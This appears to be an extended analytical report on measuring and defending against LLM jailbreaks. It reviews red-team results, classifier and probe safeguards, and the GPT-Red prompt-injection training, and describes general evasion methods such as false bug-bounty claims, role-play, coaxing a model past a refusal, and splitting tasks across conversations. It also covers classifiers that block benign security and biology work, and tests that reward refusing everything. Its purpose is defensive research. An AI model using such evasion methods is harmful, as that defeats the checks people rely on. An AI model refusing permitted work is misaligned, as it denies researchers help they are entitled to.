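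The gap can mislead on its own, though. Suppose that under attack one model falls from 99% safe answers to 85%, and another from 70% to 60%. The second has the smaller gap, 10 points against 14, but it gives unsafe answers under attack almost three times as often. Readers also need at least one of the two rates behind the gap.

The October 2025 version was a draft meant to test the method. It covered only open-weight models, and MLCommons didn't name them in the published results, so the results can't help anyone choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

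### Comparing the results

The four tests differ in nearly everything that affects a success rate.

| Test | Requests | What the testers attacked | Kind of attack | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | Wide mix, from profanity to violence | Base models | Single messages, and adaptive attacks over several turns | One attack achieves its aim |
| Timm and colleagues | Weapons and cyberattacks | Models as developers serve them to programmers | Fixed in advance | One attack works on 75% of a field |
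| AISI | Mainly biological misuse in the main comparison | Systems with their safeguards | Experts free to adapt | A reusable jailbreak that gives accurate answers |
| Goel and colleagues | Wide mix of hazards | Open-weight models | Public jailbreaks, fixed in advance | More unsafe answers than without the attack |

The choice of requests matters because developers don't protect every subject equally. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but it did find them for Grok and Gemini in all the other fields. Davies's example of 5 hours versus 10 minutes shows the same pattern within one model. An average attack success rate over many subjects, like Cisco's, can therefore be high even if a model's safeguards work well in the most dangerous subject. Good results in biology are also no reason to expect good results in cybersecurity.

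Cisco set out to test base models, but its researchers used models that developers offer through their programming interfaces, so some of the developers' filters may have been running. Filters clearly provided much of the protection in FAR.AI's test. Anthropic's system blocked every one of the plain requests before Fable 5 could answer. Fable's perfect record is therefore good evidence of how well the whole system works, but not of how well the model would refuse by itself.

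Filters also help explain the pattern in biology. Google's and xAI's systems blocked most of the plain biological requests before the model answered, but hardly any about explosives and none about cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to explain by these filters. OpenAI blocked few of the plain chemistry requests at that stage, yet FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry. The model's refusal training or a later check must have stopped the attacks.

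Cisco counted single successes and FAR.AI counted reusable jailbreaks, so a model can do badly on one measure and perfectly on the other. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, and each works on a different tenth of the requests. The attack success rate is 10%, close to Cisco's figure for Opus 4.5, but FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreak because every attack falls far short of 75%. An attacker with all ten could still get every answer by trying them in turn, but would need more than five attempts per question on average. Most of those attempts would fail, and the company could notice the failures.

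An average success rate can also understate the danger. If one attack in a thousand works on every request and the others never work, the average is only 0.1%, even though people can copy the working attack once somebody posts it.

FAR.AI's attacks were static, meaning that the researchers fixed every message in advance, even in the few attacks that had a second one. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because these cost too much to run at that scale, though they note that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models. AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and they got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The two results are consistent if a model can resist a thousand fixed attacks and still fail against someone who studies its replies for a day.

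Static tests may also favour more capable models. Ren and colleagues, cited by Conley and Chang, found that scores on static attacks tend to rise with a model's general capability, while scores on adaptive attacks depend on it much less. This fits AISI's finding that capability explains little of the variation in how well models resist human attackers.

Cisco and FAR.AI tested no models in common, but in both tests the models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up better against the harder attacks than those from Google and xAI. Because the methods were so different, this ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage. The ranking covers the first half of 2026 and July, before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out. Developers can change a ranking quickly by adding a filter, as Grok's improvement in biology between two versions suggests. A model that is safer in one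 field may also be no safer in another.

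## Whether added layers of defence hold, and what they cost legitimate users

Much of Fable 5's perfect record in FAR.AI's tests came from filters that blocked requests before the model could answer. Such added layers have held up well against simple and copied attacks, though experts have got past some of them in hours or days. These layers also block many legitimate users, especially in security and biology.

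### How a classifier learns from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. (Claude's own constitution, which describes how the chatbot should behave, is a different document.) A rule might allow questions about how vaccines work but block requests for help with making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one of these classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, developed training examples based on them, retrained the classifier on those examples and checked what it blocked. If a rule is too broad, Anthropic can change it and retrain the classifier without retraining the chatbot.

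For cybersecurity, the training examples also include attacks that Anthropic's automated red-teamers generated, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

Checking every message with a powerful classifier would take a lot of computation, so Anthropic now uses two stages. A lightweight probe screens all traffic by monitoring the chatbot's internal activity. When it flags an exchange, a stronger classifier checks both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers. The previous version checked only the answers, which made jailbreak attempts harder to recognise. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computation required.

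A classifier can catch things that the chatbot's own refusal misses, partly because it is trained only to detect harmful content and not to be helpful, which gives a role-play story less to exploit. It can also stop an answer that has already begun, whereas a model whose refusals depend on its opening words tends to continue. The probe may even catch requests that the model represents internally as harmful but answers anyway.

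A separate layer is also useful because refusal training doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the underlying model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, to accept unverifiable claims of permission like those in Talos's logs.

Like the chatbot, though, classifiers can't tell a server's owner from an intruder who sends the same words, and may miss a harmful task split across separate conversations.

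Fable 5 users learn when a classifier has passed their request to a weaker model. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch, but by August biology requests went to Opus 5. Attackers get only what the weaker model will provide. Mistaken blocks do less harm because honest users still get an answer, so Anthropic can block more requests.

But the weaker model can do harm too. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, attacks succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. Passing requests down to the weaker model keeps attackers away from abilities that only the newest model has. It protects much less against a simple password stealer, which an older model may also be able to write.

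### Attempts to break the classifiers

People spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack, according to AISI. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack without inside access had beaten the strongest classifiers that AI companies had deployed. Experts spent months on the work and used accounts exempt from bans, so a beginner with an ordinary account would have had little chance of doing the same. AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judge each one separately.

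Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had several groups attack its cybersecurity safeguards. SC Media gives the results.

| Testers | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Unnamed outside partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No help with any single-message request |
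| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| AISI | About two days | Jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to tasks with several steps |

None of these groups found a universal jailbreak, and AISI could not complete a long attack from start to finish. 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8, and Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of those safeguards.

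The test with 30 public techniques is the most relevant to attackers without jailbreaking skill, who mostly have to copy published ones. None of the techniques worked, which is encouraging, but the test covered only single messages. A copied technique might do better over a longer conversation.

The bug bounties are harder to interpret. Only two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, but many of them may have used methods that had no chance. AISI's experts found their first jailbreak in just a few hours, which suggests that skill matters far more than time, so the 1,000 hours don't show how long a particular attacker would need. AISI also warned that it had tested Fable in a hurry and in an unfamiliar setting, so its times can't be fairly compared with those for other models.

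Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could backtrack and try something else whenever it was blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones. When nobody tried to evade the safeguards, they blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's tests.

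Maor, whose company coined the term "zero-knowledge threat actor", told SC Media that safeguards like Fable's are "speed bumps rather than barricades" and are unlikely to stop attackers who have the time, resources and motivation to keep testing. AISI's results support this view. But the safeguards may be enough to stop a zero-knowledge attacker, who has far fewer resources.

Experts have also got past OpenAI's safeguards. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, although FAR.AI had found none using fixed attacks. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring by testing it against universal jailbreaks that AISI found.

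A filter works only where it is switched on. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors. Red-teaming the public product wouldn't have revealed the gap.

### A disputed jailbreak and an unpublished one

*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) said that someone had got past Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks soon after launch. The claim came from a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator.

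Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all chatbots. The company said this didn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak", which Anthropic applied only to methods that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Talking a model out of its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that the other layers failed.

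In July, Pliny said there was also an unpublished universal jailbreak. No public demonstration or independent confirmation seems to have followed. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out Pliny's claim, because Fable 5.1 is a later model and "critical" is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's severity scale.

Even if the claim is true, people without jailbreaking skill can't copy a jailbreak that nobody has published.

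### Training against an automated attacker

Filters don't make the chatbot itself harder to manipulate. To make its models more resistant, OpenAI built GPT-Red, the attacker model it later used to test Astra. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn by competing with each other (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting an AI assistant to send private data to a stranger. It can change one limited part of what the defender reads, such as an email or a search result. It tries versions of its attack on the defender, sees the responses and submits the best version. Training rewards the attacker if the attack works, and rewards the defender if it resists and still finishes the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find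 new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on some of its largest training runs of the same type.

Most of this work concerned prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions that conflict with those of the people it is supposed to obey. The instructions may come directly from a user trying to override the developer's rules, or from a web page that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that in a test against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

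OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now worked less than 10% of the time.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues excluded some of the strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, from training. On these, GPT-5.6 withstood between half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

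A model that resists nearly all prompt injections can still be easy to talk into giving dangerous answers. GPT-Red had some training on jailbreaks that seek such answers and on attacks over several turns, but less than on prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 10.3% of the attacks in OpenAI's biology jailbreak test, though that test was especially hard on older models.

OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 after the new training, and no sign that the model's better scores came from refusing legitimate requests. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 had a much more visible downside for legitimate users.

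### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing code to exploit a flaw | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
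| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Prohibited requests can have legitimate uses. For example, defenders sometimes imitate the tricks that intruders use to avoid detection. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

The second category includes much of security professionals' daily work. In penetration testing, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. Only the client's permission separates this from a crime, and a classifier can't verify permission from the text of a request. Anthropic therefore plans to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better control who gets access.

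If the classifier blocks bug-bounty work for everyone, it should defeat the most common trick in Talos's logs, which is to claim falsely that an attack is for a bug bounty. But it also denies honest bug hunters the model's help.

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which includes many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users but accepted it so it could release the model's other abilities widely.

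Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, which removes one of the main complaints. But because the model is also better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works on the classifiers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more easily than Opus 5's.

### A million requests

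Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate users if attackers are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

In general, let π be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocked requests that are harmful is then

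cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

In this example, raising c from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. For half of all blocks to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Adding a second filter can increase or reduce the number of harmless requests wrongly blocked, depending on how the two filters are combined. The table assumes that both filters have the same accuracy as the one above and make mistakes independently. It also shows a single filter with a wider safety margin, which catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones.

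| Design | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 99 | 9,999 |
| One filter, wider margin | 99.9 | 49,995 |
| Two filters, either can block | 99.99 | 19,898 |
| Two filters, both must agree | 98.01 | 100 |

On these numbers, widening the margin blocks roughly one extra harmful request and about 40,000 extra harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm that harmful request could do.

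The last row shows the appeal of a two-stage system like Anthropic's, in which the stronger classifier checks only the requests that the probe has flagged. Honest users benefit greatly if the second stage corrects most of the first stage's false alarms. The benefit is probably smaller, because both stages are likely to misclassify an ambiguous request. The stronger classifier also never checks harmful requests that the probe misses.

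### Honest users who meet the filters

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved passing a request to the weaker model. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than a false-positive rate. But if attackers are rare, nearly all of those sessions must have come from people who meant no harm, even when the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

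The average also doesn't show that blocks affect some users much more than others. A novelist might never be blocked, while a biologist would have been blocked on almost every biology question at launch.

Security researchers complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. These individual complaints don't show how often Fable refused benign requests, but Anthropic also acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

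The classifiers probably caused most of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in tests of Anthropic's general usage rules. A user who sees only that the request failed can't easily tell which layer was responsible.

Blocks can do more damage during an emergency, as when closed models refused to help OpenAI analyse the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so by that standard such refusals are mistakes. They are understandable, though, because the evidence from a break-in contains the intruder's commands and looks a lot like an attack.

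Anthropic began with a very broad classifier that blocked almost everything in biology. Its tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and harmful work can look very much like medical research. For instance, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic decided that blocking this broadly was better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

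Anthropic released the revised classifier on 7 August. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, and in Anthropic's tests they cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. People should now get Fable's own answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

The revision does much less for professional scientists. Fable still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A disease-control team investigating an outbreak would need help with this kind of virology, perhaps urgently. Anthropic's answer is to give vetted researchers a version with looser safeguards. That could work well for a large institute that has already applied, but it may be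 too slow for a small laboratory that needs help the same day.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for this to compare with the 85%. We therefore know roughly how much legitimate users benefited, but not whether the change also helped attackers.

### Tests that reward refusing everything

Robustness tests often do not measure how many legitimate requests a model refuses. Testers send harmful requests and give the model a higher score the more of them it refuses, so a model that refused every message would get a perfect score.

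Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, demonstrate this problem experimentally. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects to four small open-weight models. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The researchers then disguised both sets in the same way, using a jailbreak that changes how the text is written.

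| Model | Disguised harmful requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama refused slightly more of the harmful requests than Qwen, so a test with only harmful requests would rank it first. But its refusals no longer depended at all on whether a request was harmful, while Qwen still often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap.

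The harm gap can also show progress that the usual score does not. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three stages of training. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance, but its harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points, so the model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a test of harmful requests alone can't show whether a model recognises harm or just rejects anything unusual. They take no position on whether refusing all disguised text is sensible, though someone could argue that it is, since few honest people write that way. The results come from small models, and Llama's harm gap was zero under one disguise but 18 points under another, so the exact figures don't apply to Fable 5 or GPT-6.

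FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons when it tested Fable 5 in July, but at that time the safeguards blocked nearly all biology, harmless or not. The result is therefore much less impressive than it would be for a model that answers ordinary biology questions. Anthropic has since revised the biology classifier. Repeating the test on the revised version, with harmless biology questions included, would show whether the classifier has become more accurate or only less strict.

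## Whether a chatbot's answer gives a novice a new ability

Blocking a biologist's question obviously hinders legitimate research. The benefit of blocking an attacker's question is harder to measure, because it depends on what the attacker could have done with the answer. A question can lead to harm only if the model answers it, the answer is correct, and the person can act on it.

Suppose the warehouse clerk gets a chatbot to write a program that locks files. The model has complied, but the program may contain a mistake that stops it from running. Even if it runs, he still has to get it onto his former employer's computers without anyone noticing. The chance that his request leads to harm is roughly

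P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, if it complies) × P(he can act on it, if it is correct)

If the three chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, their product is 2%. The headline "Chatbot wrote ransomware half the time" would be true but would include only the first of the three chances.

Most jailbreak tests measure compliance, and even FAR.AI's reviewers didn't check whether answers were right. Measuring the other two factors requires different experiments, in which researchers ask the chatbot questions with known answers and have people try to use what it tells them.

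### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

A jailbreak can make a model answer a question but also make the answer worse. This is hard to measure with real weapons questions, because few people can check the answers and nobody wants to publish them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and checked them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic to be about things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse.

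They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards its accuracy. A model that normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right when jailbroken has lost 25% of its accuracy, and this loss is called the jailbreak tax. In these tests the tax ranged from almost zero to 92%, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past the refusal. A tester who only counted refusals would have given the same rating to a useful jailbreak and a nearly useless one.

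*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, reported much smaller losses. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when its reasoning time was not limited.

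Much of the difference from 2025 comes from the models. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model may misread it before trying to answer. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. The attacks also differed. The worst losses in 2025 came from jailbreaks in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request, while most of the 2026 jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking real safeguards.

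Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This is a sensible way to estimate what a skilled attacker could get, but a novice wouldn't know which of the ten to use, so their losses would probably be larger.

In both papers, how much a jailbreak reduces a model's performance depends on the kind of task. The 92% loss was on mathematics, where one mistake makes the later steps wrong. Across the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In an early trial of a multi-step biology task, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6. Jailbreaks may therefore do the most damage on long tasks, which are the ones a novice would most want to hand over.

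Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model worse, which seems right for expert attackers. The automated attack that AISI reported in February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and it got past Anthropic's classifier on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology requests. But most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against the current classifiers, so someone who copies one is more likely to get no answer than a bad answer.

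### Novices at a computer

Researchers can test whether people can use a chatbot's answers by giving some of them a chatbot and comparing their results with other people's. Four studies published in 2026 did this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave people biology problems to solve at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested people in a laboratory. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked participants to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, describes a small trial in which participants planned how to recreate a dangerous virus.

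| Task | Result with a chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biology problems at a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct with the internet alone |
| Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% with the internet alone |
| Planning four kinds of attack | Confirmed gain for radiological weapons only | Internet search alone |
| Planning to recreate a virus | Median score of zero with either of two models | Nobody worked without a chatbot |

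The computer study found the largest gain. Its 57 participants were all novices in biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the question sets, switching between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with chatbots or with only the internet.

The researchers say that chatbots made novices "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. The figure is an odds ratio, so it exaggerates the gain if read as a ratio of scores. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 18% accuracy, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds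 to about 12% to 27% accuracy from the same starting point.

Novices with chatbots scored 41% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, a big improvement on the 10% scored by novices without them. Experts working without AI scored 31%. The exception was a long virology exercise, where chatbots didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, so part of the chatbots' value may be in finding the right source.

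A chatbot can help novices answer more questions correctly without helping them tell which answers are correct. When participants with chatbots said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. At that rate, three such answers would all be correct about one time in eleven, if the errors were independent. The chatbots working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were also discarding good advice or failing to ask for it.

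The safeguards were on in this study, and its most quoted result is that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The researchers got this figure by having AI models look for signs of trouble in what participants had written. It would include anyone who never met a refusal, which could easily happen on dual-use tasks, and might include people who met one but didn't mention it. Some participants also had experience of prompt engineering or red-teaming, so they may have had jailbreaking skill even though they lacked domain expertise. The figure suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of this kind of work, but it does not suggest that novices could get past a refusal.

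Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, compared attack plans made by people using an AI model with plans made by people using only a search engine. A third group planned with the search engine one day and revised the plan with the model the next. For most kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, and nobody could have a degree in it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but model-assisted plans were clearly better overall only for radiological weapons.

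That study used a version of the model that Amazon was testing before release, so the result doesn't describe what the public can get. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier planning trial by Anthropic, which found that Claude Opus 4 raised novices' scores by a factor of 2.53. Trials from that period often had only eight to ten participants.

Reflection AI's trial was small too. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift. The median is also the wrong measure if one novice in twenty can score as high as 56. With only twenty people in the trial, the true share of such novices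 could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest laboratory trial of its kind. It recruited 153 people with almost no relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025. The participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

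In the trial, four of the 77 people with chatbots (5%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (7%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the others would finish. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

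So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. At these success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the chatbot group did so about six days sooner. People with chatbots also tended to get further through each task. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimate that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main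 comparison. Still, it suggests that a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

The researchers used versions of the models without safety classifiers. This was the right choice for measuring how much the answers help novices, but it means the trial can't show how often safeguards would have withheld those answers. The low completion rate reflects the difficulty of laboratory work and the limits of mid-2025 models, and isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

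### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

One reading of the trial is that lab work is hard for a novice to do from written instructions alone. Experienced biologists have a lot of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by doing the work and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may still get it wrong. The popularity of YouTube fits this reading, since videos can show these details directly. If this reading is correct, a jailbroken chatbot is much less dangerous than its test scores suggest.

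RAND, an American research institute, had already published a reply to the general argument. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that people overrate tacit knowledge and that models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024, which gave them accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

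This is good evidence about whether the answers were correct, but weaker evidence about novices, because the authors knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, and no beginner tried to follow the instructions. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult practical work, but not how many others tried and failed.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, separate basic technique from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow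 cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

A reanalysis of the trial's records further supports them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined how the 77 people with chatbots handled one task. They had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting work at the bench. In the original coding, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials. But many had ordered several options, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

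| Stage of the task | People, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked and 17 had a workable one. The chatbots had often given wrong advice. Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. However, people with workable plans may also have been more careful workers, and some of those with unworkable plans might have failed in the lab even with a better plan.

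This matters because bad advice is a much less lasting obstacle than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain.

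Hands-on skill is still a barrier. Seventeen people in the trial had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory. Everyone in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find without arousing suspicion. But part of what looked like a lack of skill in 2025 was a lack of good advice, so the trial is a poor reason to relax safeguards on newer models.

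People who already have laboratory skills may need only a chatbot's advice. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the users were scientists.

### A ransomware seller who depended on the model

Developing software requires no hands-on laboratory work. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake, so the user needs much less skill to turn an answer into something that works.

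In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal based in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and had offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have built or repaired essential parts of the software without Claude, including the encryption and the techniques for avoiding detection. Anthropic banned the account.

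If Anthropic was right, this is a clear case of a chatbot giving someone an ability they lacked. The seller also did better than most novices in Cisco Talos's logs, whose tools worked but did little. The case predates Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

However, Anthropic inferred that the seller depended on Claude from how the seller used it, and nobody tested what the seller could have done with another model or with code from the internet. The seller clearly knew something about the criminal market and what its customers wanted. Those customers may have gained little, because criminals were selling ready-made ransomware long before chatbots could write it. The fact that the seller's ransomware was on sale also doesn't show that it worked well.

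The case also shows how one person's success can spread to buyers, who don't need to program, get past a refusal or even use a chatbot. For harms that people can package and sell, the number of novices who can get past the safeguards may matter less than whether any capable seller can.

### What a refused user can get elsewhere

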